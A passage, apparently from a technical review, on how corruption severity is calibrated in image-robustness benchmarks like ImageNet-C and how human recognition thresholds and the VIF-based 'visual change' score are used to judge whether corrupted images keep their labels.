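The same setting can affect two photographs very differently. The effect of noise, blur and pixelation depends on the object's size, as the goldfinch shows, and the effect of the contrast corruption depends on the original contrast. The effect of fog depends on brightness. At level 5, a photograph with white highlights keeps 25% of its contrast, but a dim one whose brightest value is 0.5 keeps 0.5/3.5, or about 14%. The fog's cloud pattern also differs for every image, so a thick patch may cover the object in one picture and an empty corner in another.

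The brightness corruption can erase an object. At level 5, the code adds 0.5 to every pixel's brightness and caps the result at 1. This makes a black cat in a dark room easier to see, but it turns a colourless photograph of a polar bear on snow completely white if every value is already above 0.5.

The corruptions also have no common unit. A blur radius of 10 pixels can't be converted into a noise level of 0.38, and the code contains no such conversion. Contrast and fog are the most comparable, because both shrink differences within the photograph. Level 5 of contrast keeps 5% of those differences, while level 5 of fog keeps 25%, the same as a contrast setting between levels 2 and 3. But fog also adds a distracting pattern, so it is unclear which is worse for a viewer.

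The steps between levels are also uneven. Each level of Gaussian noise is roughly 1.5 times as strong as the one before. Levels 3 and 4 of fog have the same thickness and differ only in the texture of the cloud. The elastic transform, which bends the image, can shift reference points by up to 10% of the image's width at level 1 and 20% at level 2. Levels 3 to 5 limit these shifts to 2% and distort small regions instead.

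The severity levels are not comparable across image sizes either. Level 5 Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.38 for full-sized images, 0.18 in the version for images 64 pixels wide, and 0.10 in the version for images 32 pixels wide. Weaker settings make sense when an object covers fewer pixels. In an earlier draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that results on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

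### How later benchmarks set strength

Some builders of later benchmarks replaced hand-picked settings with a calibration procedure. What they calibrated against was usually a model or an image statistic.

MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, is an exception. Mu and Gilmer (2019) chose one strength per corruption, strong enough to lower models' accuracy but weak enough that a person would still see the same digit. They judged the second condition by looking through the images themselves, but they knew what the benchmark was for, and they report no accuracy figures for independent viewers.

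Their training results offer better support. A simple network trained on clean digits scored 91.2% on average across the corruptions. When they trained it further on each corruption in turn and tested it on that same corruption, the average rose to 99.15%, close to its 99.22% on clean digits. By the information test, the corruptions preserved nearly all the labels. Digits are an easy case, though, with ten classes and one large object per picture.

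Mintun and colleagues wanted new corruptions that looked unlike those in ImageNet-C but were no harder. They adapted 30 image filters and noise patterns, each at ten strengths, and tried to keep the images interpretable to people at every strength. They then assembled candidate sets of ten corruptions, with five strengths each, and kept only sets on which a baseline model's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. A standard ResNet-50 has an error of 57.7% on the finished benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"), and 58.1% on ImageNet-C.

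The builders therefore used model error to set the strength and their own impression to check legibility. They report no human experiment. The matching holds up fairly well for other models. For each of five models that do not rely mainly on altered training images, the errors on the two benchmarks were within 3.4 percentage points of each other. However, the matching applies only to the average. ResNet-50's error on individual corruptions ranges from 32% on "sparkles" to 85% on concentric sine waves.

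Two corruptions can also produce the same error while preserving different numbers of labels. Suppose one corruption blanks out 58 of every 100 pictures and leaves the rest untouched, and the model classifies only the untouched ones correctly. Its error would be 58%. A second corruption would produce the same error if it left all 100 pictures clear to a person but caused the model to misclassify 58 of them.

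Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, calibrated severity against the images themselves. Their corruptions take account of how far away objects are, which ImageNet-C's fog does not. The share of an object's light that reaches the camera through their fog is t = exp(−βd), where d is the distance and β is the fog's density. If half the light from an object 10 metres away gets through, a quarter does at 20 metres and a sixteenth at 40. A bird in the foreground can therefore keep its label in fog that hides one further back.

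Kar and colleagues set the strengths of their corruptions using SSIM, which measures how closely two images agree in local brightness, contrast and structure. For corruptions with a match in ImageNet-C, such as motion blur, they adjusted each level until the average SSIM was the same in both benchmarks. They kept most of the other corruptions in a similar range. They report doing this on 16,000 images from Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes. They also applied the corruptions to ImageNet's validation images to make ImageNet-3DCC.

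This makes severity more comparable across corruptions than using raw parameters would. But an average SSIM gives the same weight to damage to the sky as to damage to the bird. Because the target values came from ImageNet-C, any level that was too strong there is likely to be too strong in the new benchmark.

Of these benchmarks, CCC (Continuously Changing Corruptions) relies most on model error to set severity. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to test models that keep adapting to incoming images without labels. Earlier tests of such models used the level 5 images from all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, one corruption after another. Press and colleagues objected that difficulty varied considerably between corruptions, which made it hard to tell whether a model was getting worse or the images were getting harder.

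CCC applies two corruptions to each image and slowly fades one out as the other grows. The researchers divided ImageNet-C's levels into steps of 0.25, applied each combination to 5,000 validation images and measured the accuracy of a ResNet-50. This took more than 463 million corrupted images. They then chose paths through the combinations that kept accuracy close to a target of 34% for the easy version, 17% for the medium and 2% for the hard. *RDumb++* (2026) still uses the medium version to compare adaptation methods, also with a ResNet-50.

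The targets are constant for ResNet-50, but they depend on the model as well as the pictures. On the medium version, ResNet-50 scores 17.3%, while an unadapted vision transformer (a newer type of network) scores 42.0%. Many pictures that ResNet-50 misclassifies evidently still contain enough information for the transformer to classify them correctly.

On the hard version, ResNet-50 gets 1.5% right without adapting. The best adaptation method raises this to 9.6%, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so at least some of the original failures came from the model rather than the images. The 90% that the adapted model still gets wrong could include both images that people would recognize and images that nobody could identify. The calibration fixes ResNet-50's accuracy regardless of how many images of each kind there are.

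## At what strength people stop recognising objects

A corrupted picture keeps its label under the recognition test as long as people can still tell what it shows. Researchers find the limit by showing people pictures at increasing strengths of a corruption and recording how often they choose the right category. The recognition threshold is the strength at which accuracy falls below a chosen level.

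### A curve with a ceiling and a floor

Participants usually face a forced-choice task. Plotted against strength, their accuracy tends to form an S-shaped curve. It stays near a ceiling while the corruption is mild, drops over a middle range, and levels off at the score that guessing would earn. In symbols,

accuracy at strength s = g + (1 − g − m) × F(s),

where g is the accuracy of pure guessing, m is the share of pictures that people get wrong even without corruption, and F(s) falls from 1 for an intact picture to 0 for an unrecognisable one.

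The share m can be large. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) showed participants clear colour photographs of cats for a fifth of a second. Participants clicked "cat" 77.5% of the time and "dog" 11.7%. The researchers suspect that in some ImageNet photographs the animal is too small and far back to identify at a glance.

The choice of threshold on the curve is a matter of convention. Geirhos and colleagues chose 50% correct. ModelFest, a shared set of measurements of how faint a pattern people can detect, uses 84%. Neither figure describes any single picture. An average of 50% could mean that people always recognise half the pictures and never the others, or that they recognise every picture half the time. A benchmark builder could sort the pictures into valid and invalid items only in the first case.

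### Sixteen icons and a fifth of a second

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) extended the work to 12 kinds of distortion and 82,880 trials. They grouped ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, because people naturally call a German shepherd a dog. With 16 categories, a random guess is right 6.25% of the time.

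Each trial lasted 2.2 seconds. A small square marked the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, the picture appeared for 200, and a patch of random noise, called a mask, covered the same spot for another 200. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons, with instructions to guess if unsure. About 2% of trials had no click and were counted as errors. The mask limits how much the brain can keep processing the picture after it disappears. The researchers used it because they wanted a fair comparison with neural networks that process each image in a single pass.

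Most of the experiments had five or six participants, all students, one of whom was also an author of the paper. They sat in a dark room with their chins on a rest, 1.2 metres from a picture about 6.5 centimetres wide. In an experiment with eight strengths, each person saw 160 pictures at each strength, in random order and without repeats. Five people therefore gave 800 answers per strength, which brought the sampling error of the average below two percentage points. A group this small provides little information about how much people in general differ.

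*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports 85,120 trials with 90 participants. The trials covered the same 12 distortions, with four people for each, and five additional sets of sketches, silhouettes and restyled pictures. This time everyone in an experiment saw the same pictures, so the researchers could compare mistakes picture by picture.

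### Where accuracy falls

For the noise experiment, the researchers converted the photographs to grey, reduced their contrast to 30%, and added a random value between −w and w to each pixel. The 2017 paper gives these human accuracies:

| Noise width w | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.5% |
| 0.1 | 75.1% |
| 0.35 | 45.6% |
| 0.6 | 16.8% |

Accuracy hardly changes up to a noise width of 0.1 and then falls steeply. By linear interpolation between neighbouring figures, it reaches 50% at a width of about 0.31. The threshold would be 0.1 with a 75% criterion and 0.57 with a 20% criterion. With ModelFest's 84% criterion there would be no threshold, because people scored below 84% even without noise.

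Geirhos and colleagues (2021) give a cruder limit for other distortions. They excluded from their model scores every strength at which people's average accuracy was below 20%, reasoning that people could no longer identify the pictures and were guessing. The table shows those strengths.

| Distortion | Strongest setting with at least 20% correct | Next setting, below 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, width | 0.35 | 0.6 |
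| Low-pass filtering (Gaussian blur), standard deviation | 10 pixels | 15 pixels |
| Contrast remaining | 5% | 3% |
| Phase noise, largest shift | 120° | 150° |

Low-pass filtering removes fine detail and keeps the coarse pattern of light and dark, while phase noise keeps the detail but misplaces it. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, some broad and some narrow, and phase noise shifts each wave by a random amount. At 180° the positions are completely random and no outline survives.

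People's accuracy falls furthest when contrast is reduced. In 2017, they scored between 91% and 94% at full contrast and were at chance at 1% contrast. At least 14 points of that drop came between 5% and 1% contrast, where images look almost uniformly grey.

The 2017 study also used eidolons, pictures scrambled by a program whose "reach" setting controls the strength. When the scrambling kept local detail intact, people were right 75.3% of the time at a reach of 8, and in the 2021 experiments their accuracy fell below 20% at a reach of 64. When the scrambling also broke up local detail, accuracy fell below 20% at a reach of 16, so two distortions controlled by the same setting can have thresholds a factor of four apart.

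These experiments became known for their results on neural networks, which are now out of date. At a noise width of 0.1, people's accuracy had fallen by about five percentage points, while VGG-16's had fallen from 89.9% to 44.0% and AlexNet's from 70.0% to 19.3%. People could still recognise most of the pictures, so most of the networks' additional errors were real failures. By 2021 the best models equalled or beat people on most of the 17 image sets. People were still ahead on five, including low-pass filtering.

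### Dogs and flamingos under blur and noise

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, tested a finer distinction and set no time limit. They asked 15 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to sort dogs into ten ImageNet breeds. Workers first studied 25 photographs of each breed and could look at them again while answering. They averaged 92.9% on clean pictures, after the researchers excluded one worker who scored 8%.

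The distorted pictures had either Gaussian blur (standard deviation of 2 to 10 pixels) or Gaussian noise (standard deviation of 40 to 200 on the 0–255 brightness scale). Accuracy fell faster for blur than for noise, though this difference depends partly on the ranges chosen.

In a laboratory follow-up, *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) showed eight participants pictures for only 100 milliseconds each. The pictures came from eight categories that are easy to tell apart, such as flamingo, leopard and elephant, and participants scored 99.3% on clean ones. People again did much better on blurred and noisy pictures than networks trained only on clean ones. No mask followed the pictures, so participants probably had more than 100 milliseconds to process each one.

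Both studies first showed each picture at its strongest distortion, so that nobody could recognise a blurred dog from having seen it clearly. If the answer was wrong, the picture was shown again later at a weaker level. If it was right, the researchers counted all the weaker levels as right. This procedure comes closer to finding a threshold for each picture, but lucky guesses raise the scores. With ten breeds, a worker who recognised nothing and guessed afresh each time would score 10% at the strongest level, 19% at the next (1 − 0.9²) and 41% at the weakest of the five (1 − 0.9⁵). With eight categories, the last figure would be 49%.

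The researchers tested networks the same way to keep the comparison fair. But at high distortion, networks without special training put nearly every picture in one or two classes. A network that repeats a wrong answer gains nothing from another try, so the procedure may have exaggerated how much better people did than networks.

### What raises the threshold and what lowers it

People stop recognising objects at a lower distortion strength when they see each image only briefly. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more than 200 milliseconds, and the mask shown after each image also makes the task harder.

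A reanalysis of their data suggests one reason. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, slightly blurred the pictures from the 2021 experiments before giving them to a vision model. With a blur of 2.5 pixels, the model's mistakes fell more often on the pictures that people had also got wrong. A measure of this agreement, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.28 to 0.37, closing about half the gap to the agreement between two people. Wolff and colleagues point to older measurements showing that at short exposures people pick up coarse patterns much better than fine ones.

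Someone who sees a picture for 200 milliseconds may in effect see a slightly blurred copy, in which case a longer look would bring back some fine detail. The extra time should help most with fine distinctions and hardly at all with heavy blur. Two Gaussian blurs in a row act like a single blur whose variance is the sum of theirs, so a viewer's own 2.5-pixel blur would turn a 10-pixel blur into one of about 10.3 pixels.

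People with unlimited time can make fine distinctions in distorted pictures. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, van Dyck and Gruber (2020) trained 65 people online to tell seven kinds of primate apart, including gibbons and spider monkeys, and let them answer at their own pace. Median accuracy was 85.7% on natural photographs and fell to 81.0%, 76.2% and 61.9% under increasingly strong whirl distortion, still far above the 14% expected from guessing. Each person saw only 21 pictures per strength. The study also had no group with a time limit, so it can't show how much the extra time helped.

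People can recognise broad categories under stronger corruption than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because broad categories require less detail. Results on 16 categories therefore give only an upper limit on the threshold for the fine classes. Under the same viewing conditions, a corruption strong enough to hide that an object is a bird also hides its species, but a weaker one may hide only the species.

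Laboratory conditions probably raise the threshold compared with crowd work. Geirhos and colleagues list a calibrated screen, a fixed viewing distance, an eye test and a room free of distractions. The screen matters most for low-contrast pictures, which sunlight on a laptop can hide completely. Crowd workers, however, can lean in and take their time. Dodge and Karam's workers spent a median of six seconds on each clean picture. None of these studies showed the same pictures in both settings, so the size of the difference is unknown.

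People probably stop recognising objects at lower strengths when the strengths are mixed at random. Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2017 that people tend to do better when all the pictures in a block have the same strength, and that their noise figures might be too low as a result.

Guessing raises the threshold, because some right answers come from people who recognised nothing. If people recognise a share k of the pictures and click at random on the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/16. At 50% accuracy they recognised 47% of the pictures, and at 20% they recognised about 15%. But guesses are seldom random. Five of the 16 icons are animals, so someone who can tell only that a picture shows an animal will pick the right icon a fifth of the time. People could therefore reach the 20% limit on animal pictures without recognising any of them.

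The pattern of mistakes might show how much people still see at that point. Geirhos released the individual answers from the 2018 experiments in *Generalisation humans DNNs*. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, searched them for imbalanced confusions, such as mistaking cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. They found some imbalance in 71% of category pairs for people and 54% for neural networks, but the networks' imbalances were more than three times as large. Networks tend to give the same few answers when the picture gets worse. In the 2017 study, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the pictures at a noise width of 0.35.

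People's scattered mistakes could mean that they still saw something useful, or that they were guessing. Caglar and colleagues count a pair as unbalanced if there is any difference at all, and random clicks rarely split exactly evenly.

### Comparing the results with ImageNet-C

None of these experiments tested people on ImageNet-C itself, with its 1,000 classes and all five severity levels. Their results can be roughly compared with three of its corruptions once the units are converted.

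Noise of width w, with values spread evenly between −w and w, has a standard deviation of w/√3. ImageNet-C adds its noise to pictures at full contrast, whereas the laboratory pictures had 30% contrast. Relative to the picture, level 5 noise, with a standard deviation of 0.38, is therefore as strong as laboratory noise with a width of 0.38 × 0.3 × √3, or about 0.20. People scored 75.1% and 45.6% at the tested widths on either side of this value, and linear interpolation gives 63%. The conversion ignores colour and the clipping of extreme values, but it suggests that people could name the broad category in most level 5 pictures after seeing them for a fifth of a second.

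Dodge and Karam found something similar with dog breeds. In preliminary tests, people still did well with noise at a standard deviation of 100 out of 255, or 0.39, so the researchers extended the range to 200. They give no accuracy for the preliminary tests, and larger pictures would have made the task easier by giving people more pixels to average over.

A defocus-blur disk of radius r has a standard deviation of r/2 in each direction, so the 10-pixel radius at level 5 corresponds to a Gaussian blur of about 5 pixels. People still scored at least 20% at twice that blur, so level 5 is well within this very lenient limit.

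Recognition looks more doubtful when contrast is reduced. Level 5 keeps 5% of the contrast, which is the lowest contrast at which people in the laboratory reached 20% accuracy. When Geirhos and colleagues compared file formats in their contrast experiment, three participants scored on average 2.7 points lower with JPEG files, which ImageNet-C also uses, than with lossless ones. An ordinary screen in a bright room would make the task harder, though more viewing time might help.

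All three comparisons concern broad categories, and a threshold for the full list of classes would be lower by an unknown amount. That threshold is hard to measure because most people don't know the names of a hundred dog breeds, as Geirhos and colleagues point out in defence of their 16 categories. Participants would need training first, and Dodge and Karam cite an average of about a minute per picture for people choosing among all 1,000 classes. ImageNet-C has 75 combinations of corruption and level, so a complete study would need 48,000 trials at 640 per combination, the number per strength in the 2021 experiments. Both large laboratory studies ran more trials than that, but at a minute each, 48,000 would take 800 hours.

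## Turning human data into a limit on severity

The laboratory experiments give recognition thresholds as noise widths, blur radii and percentages of contrast. These make poor limits for a whole benchmark because the same value affects some photographs more than others. A research group at the University of Toronto instead used visual change, a score that a program computes by comparing each corrupted image with its original. It runs from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (all visual information lost). The group then measured how well people recognise objects at different levels of visual change.

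### From pixels to visual change

The score comes from Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which Sheikh and Bovik (2006) introduced in *Image Information and Visual Quality* to predict how people rate the quality of distorted pictures. VIF is the amount of information about the original scene that a viewer could extract from the distorted picture, divided by the amount the same viewer could extract from the original. If the viewer could extract 2.0 bits per pixel from the distorted picture and 2.1 from the original, VIF is about 0.95. If the distorted picture still yields 2.0 bits but the original yields 5.0, VIF is 0.40.

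To estimate these amounts, Sheikh and Bovik split a picture into fine patterns of light and dark at different orientations. They describe a distortion by two local effects: it weakens the patterns, as blur does, and it adds random noise. They also assume that the viewer's eye and brain add a little noise of their own. For one piece of detail, the information in bits is

original: ½ log₂(1 + S/N)

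distorted picture: ½ log₂(1 + g²S/(N + V)),

where S is the strength (variance) of the detail, N the viewer's own noise, V the noise that the distortion adds, and g the share of the detail's amplitude that remains.

If S is 15 and N is 1, the original provides ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits. Adding noise with V = 4 reduces this to ½ log₂(1 + 15/5) = 1 bit, so VIF is 0.5. A blur that reduces the amplitude to 45% also leaves about 1 bit, so VIF can score noise and blur on the same scale.

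The Toronto group defines visual change as

visual change = max(0, 1 − VIF).

The maximum keeps the visual change from being negative when VIF exceeds 1. In one example from Sheikh and Bovik, a photograph with enhanced contrast has a VIF of 1.10, so its visual change is 0. A blurred one has a VIF of 0.07 and a visual change of 0.93, and a heavily compressed one has a VIF of 0.10 and a visual change of 0.90.

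VIF predicts opinions about picture quality well, but Sheikh and Bovik did not test it on recognition. Between 20 and 25 people rated how visible and annoying the flaws in each picture were, without having to name any objects, and VIF's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.95. A given VIF value corresponded to about the same rating for every type of distortion in good and medium pictures, but the rating varied with the type of distortion in poor pictures, where recognition fails.

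VIF also gives one score for the whole picture, and most of the information it measures is in edges and textured areas. If a smooth grey car is in front of a leafy hedge, the score depends more on the hedge than on the car.

### Why the score fails for shifts and rotations

VIF compares each place in the distorted picture with the same place in the original. If the whole photograph shifts sideways, the details no longer line up, so VIF counts them as lost even though they are all still there.

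*Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) measured how much small shifts and rotations affect VIF's agreement with human ratings. On a standard set of rated pictures, VIF's ranking had a correlation of 0.964 with the human ranking. The correlation fell to 0.296 when the researchers shifted the originals by 5% before the comparison, and to 0.433 with a rotation of 3 degrees. People would barely notice such a rotation, because the average detection threshold for natural pictures was 3.6 degrees in *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024).

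The Toronto group therefore limits visual change to corruptions that alter pixels in place, such as noise, blur and brightness changes. This also rules out ImageNet-C's elastic transform, which moves parts of the picture around.

### Car or not car

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu et al., 2022) defines a human-tolerated range of visual change, within which human performance does not fall significantly. The goal was to require that changes that don't affect people's decisions also don't affect the decisions of safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars.

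They started with 50 transformations from ImageNet-C and a software library, and kept those that could vary continuously and matched a checklist of hazards for computer vision. To save money, they tested only one transformation per hazard, which left eight.

For each transformation, they sampled 1,000 pairs of original and transformed photographs, with strengths spread evenly over the range of settings. About 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether each picture showed a car, under the same 200-millisecond limit as in the laboratory experiments. Five people judged each picture, which gave 40,000 answers for transformed pictures and 40,000 for originals. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

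The researchers then grouped the pairs into equal-width intervals of visual change, calculated people's accuracy in each interval, and smoothed the curve. For each interval, they used a binomial test, which gives the probability of that many errors if people were as accurate as they were on the original images. The limit is the amount of visual change at which accuracy drops significantly.

Suppose people are right about 95% of the originals, and an interval contains 100 answers. If accuracy had not really dropped, ten or more errors would occur less than 3% of the time, so a score of 90% counts as a significant drop. Nine or more errors would occur about 6% of the time, so 91% does not count. With 1,000 answers, a score just under 94% would count. The human-tolerated range can therefore include some loss of accuracy, and it would probably shrink with more answers.

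Hu and colleagues also calculated a limit for consistency, the share of transformed pictures that got the same answer as the original. The limits for ImageNet photographs are:

| Transformation | Limit for accuracy | Limit for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
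| RGB (a colour change) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People could still tell cars from other things when defocus blur had removed nearly all the information that VIF measures. One likely reason is that Sheikh and Bovik calculated VIF from only the finest level of detail, which blur destroys first and which a viewer hardly needs to spot a car. They also ignored colour. If Hu and colleagues did the same, colour jitter could make a picture look very strange without raising its score much, which might explain that transformation's low limit.

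The limits range from 0.48 to 0.98, so no single cutoff would work for all eight transformations. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting people in aerial search-and-rescue photographs, shows the same problem with contrast, a simpler image statistic. Its simulated smoke and dust reduce contrast to nearly the same level, but one detector found 39% of the people under one and 6% under the other.

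The limits also depend on the photographs. Hu and colleagues repeated four of the transformations on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. The limit for JPEG compression fell from 0.94 to 0.60, and the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61.

The researchers tested whether the ImageNet limits would hold for other photographs from the same collection by recalculating the curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the photographs. The new curves matched those from the full data within the margin of error. This is weak evidence, because each subset was part of the full data and every photograph came from the same car task.

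### How an easy question raises the limit

A person who guesses on "car or not car" has a 50% chance of being right, so lucky guesses hide more of a loss in recognition than they do with 16 categories. If the share of pictures that people recognise falls from 100% to 90% and they guess on the rest, accuracy falls to 95% with two choices and to 90.6% with 16. The drop is about half as large with two choices, so detecting it takes roughly four times as many answers. With the same number of answers, a two-choice test will therefore tend to detect the loss only at a higher visual change.

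People also don't need to recognise an object to know that it isn't a car. Someone who can make out four legs can answer correctly without knowing whether they belong to a dog or a sheep. A participant who answers "not car" whenever they see only grey fuzz will be right about every such picture that doesn't contain a car.

The two-way task also cannot show when people can no longer make finer distinctions. The limit could be 0.98 for "car" but much lower for "convertible", which is one of ImageNet's classes.

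A limit on severity always applies to a particular question. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023), the same group's follow-up on more complex tasks, separates finding an object from naming it once found, with human data for each.

Hu and colleagues applied a stricter standard to models than to people. They counted a loss in human accuracy only if a statistical test detected it, but a model met the accuracy requirement only if they could show with 95% confidence that it did no worse within the human-tolerated range than on the original images. None of the 13 models met this requirement. ResNet-50 missed it for Gaussian noise with an estimated loss of less than half a percentage point.

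### Sixteen categories over the whole scale

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with a harder question, asking 7,718 participants to choose among the 16 everyday categories from the laboratory studies under the same time limit. It tested 14 corruptions, nine of them from ImageNet-C, and collected about 70,000 answers for corrupted pictures and 50,000 for originals.

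For every corruption, people's accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point and much faster after it. For uniform noise, the turning point was at a visual change of about 0.8. The curve for Gaussian noise was statistically indistinguishable from this one, although the limit for Gaussian noise in the car task was 0.91. In terms of VIF, people began to struggle with 16 categories when about 20% of the visual information was left, but could still spot cars with 9%. The comparison is rough because the 16-category limit is a turning point and the car limit is based on a significant drop, but one would expect people to tolerate more noise in the easier car task.

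The four kinds of noise in the study had such similar curves that human data for one could be used for the others. The same was true of five kinds of blur, though not of motion blur. Shen and colleagues suggest finding such groups quickly by showing people pairs of pictures and asking whether both have the same corruption. They estimate that this takes five minutes of viewing and answering per pair of corruptions, compared with more than five and a half hours for a full experiment.

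The study did not include fog or reduced contrast. A 16-category limit would have been especially useful for contrast, where the laboratory results cast the most doubt on ImageNet-C's level 5.

Instead of cutting the scale off at a limit, Shen and colleagues compare a model with people along its whole length. They divide the scale into 40 intervals and fit a smooth curve to the accuracy in each. Let h(v) be people's accuracy at visual change v, and m(v) the model's. The areas under these curves, H and M, are the average accuracies if every amount of visual change is equally common. The human-relative index, HMRI, is

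HMRI = 1 − (area where h(v) is above m(v)) / H.

An index of 1 means the model is at least as accurate as the average participant at every point on the scale. A companion index, MRSI, is the area where the model is more accurate than people, divided by M. It is 0 if the model is never more accurate.

Suppose people classify images correctly 90% of the time up to a visual change of 0.8 and 40% of the time beyond it. A model scores 75% and 50% on the same two ranges.

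- People's area is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80.
- The model's area is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70.
- People lead by 0.15 over the first stretch, an area of 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12.
- The model leads by 0.10 over the second, an area of 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02.

HMRI is 1 − 0.12/0.80 = 0.85, and MRSI is 0.02/0.70, or about 0.03. The model's lead on the second stretch does not raise its HMRI, so it cannot make up for failures on pictures that people recognise easily.

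HMRI also reduces the influence of invalid items without anyone having to identify them. People guessing among 16 categories are right about 6% of the time, so a model can trail them by at most about 6 points on such items. Average accuracy does not have this limit. However, HMRI depends on the conditions of the human experiment. If people would have recognised more images given more viewing time, a model can reach an index of 1 while misclassifying images whose labels are still valid.

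Under Gaussian noise, none of the 21 models in the study, all from 2023 or earlier, reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy, although three beat people at very high visual change. The gap between models and people was largest for blur. Fine-tuning a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 images corrupted over a wide range raised its HMRI for glass blur from 0.57 to 0.77, so much of its deficit came from a lack of training on such images.

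### How much of the scale ImageNet-C covers

Shen and colleagues also measured where ImageNet-C's images fall on the scale. They counted an interval as covered if it contained at least 20 images.

| Corruption | Share of the scale that ImageNet-C covers |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% |
| Frost | 43.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% |
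| Impulse noise | 38.5% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% |

Coverage can be low because mild images are missing, so low coverage does not mean that labels are wrong. ImageNet-C has almost no Gaussian-noise images with a visual change below 0.5, and no defocus-blur images with a change below 0.2 or above 0.8.

Hu and colleagues compared the corruption ranges in ImageNet-C with the ranges people tolerated. ImageNet-C's range was narrower for Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost. It was wider for brightness, so some of the brightness images are altered more than people can tolerate, even in the car task.

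This is evidence that some of ImageNet-C's strong corruptions leave images recognisable. The evidence is clearest for defocus blur, where the images only reach 0.8 and the limit is 0.98. It is less clear for Gaussian noise, where the range starts near 0.5 and covers 44% of the scale, so it ends near 0.94, slightly past the limit of 0.91. The laboratory results also suggest that level 5 noise lowers people's accuracy considerably even with 16 broad categories. Many of these pictures may therefore still be recognisable as members of a broad category, such as cars, but not as the specific class that ImageNet-C records.

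*SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering the internal representations of image models, leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C on the grounds that the damage often hides the object, but it gives no human data to support this. For defocus blur, at least, this rule would discard many pictures in which people can still recognise a car.

The choice of severity range affects which model scores higher. Under Gaussian noise, a ResNet-50 called SIN, trained on pictures with altered textures, scored higher on ImageNet-C than SIN_IN_IN, a variant also trained on ordinary photographs. When Shen and colleagues gave equal weight to the whole scale, SIN_IN_IN scored higher. Two versions of another model, NoisyMix, were almost tied on ImageNet-C, but the newer one was better over the whole scale.

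Shen and colleagues call the ImageNet-C results biased because the benchmark leaves out mild noise. But it can still be a fair test of strong noise, and weighting every amount of visual change equally is also a choice. Equal weighting gives a fifth of the weight to changes above 0.8, where people's accuracy under noise is already falling fast. The researchers acknowledge that other weights may suit particular uses, such as giving heavy snow more weight for systems in the Arctic.

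Hu and colleagues also found that rankings changed, but their result is harder to interpret. On defocus blur, ResNet-50 ranked last of six models by accuracy on ImageNet-C and fourth by drop in accuracy within the human-tolerated range. Part of that change may come from ranking models by drop in accuracy instead of accuracy itself. All six models also scored between 99.0% and 99.5% on the benchmark images, so the margins were tiny. If those images were a fair sample of ImageNet, where only about ten of the 1,000 classes are kinds of car, a model that always answered "not car" would score about 99%.

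Ranking models by consistency can give yet another order. In Shen and colleagues' study, one vision transformer was more accurate than another network under Gaussian noise but changed its answers more often when the noise was added. Consistency doesn't depend on the source label, so ImageNet's labelling mistakes cannot distort it, but a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after the corruption gets full credit.

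### Asking about each picture directly

Like the laboratory thresholds, a limit on visual change describes an average rather than any single picture. *SnapBench* (2026), a test of searching with phone photographs, used a more direct check in which annotators marked whether the target was identifiable in each of 750 pictures at the highest severity, about 50 for each of 15 kinds of alteration.

The target was identifiable in 95% of the pictures with compression, motion blur or rotation, but in only 10% of those with mosaic patterns, watermarks, low light, downscaling or cropping. This method works for crops and rotations, which VIF cannot handle, and gives a result for each picture. But a person must look at every picture the benchmark builder wants to keep, which for ImageNet-C would mean 3.75 million judgements. An annotator who already knows the target may also find it easier to see than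 someone who has to name it.

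## When models recognise what people cannot

A benchmark item can be valid even if people cannot identify the picture. When Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs covered with geometric shapes, it recognised most of the objects that people missed. Those pictures contain enough information for a correct answer, but a rule that discards every picture annotators cannot identify would remove them.

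### One dark photograph, three ways to mark it

Suppose a photograph of an elephant is so dark that nobody can tell what it shows, but a model classifies it as an elephant. A researcher could leave the photograph out, mark the answer correct, or penalise the model for having higher confidence than people do.

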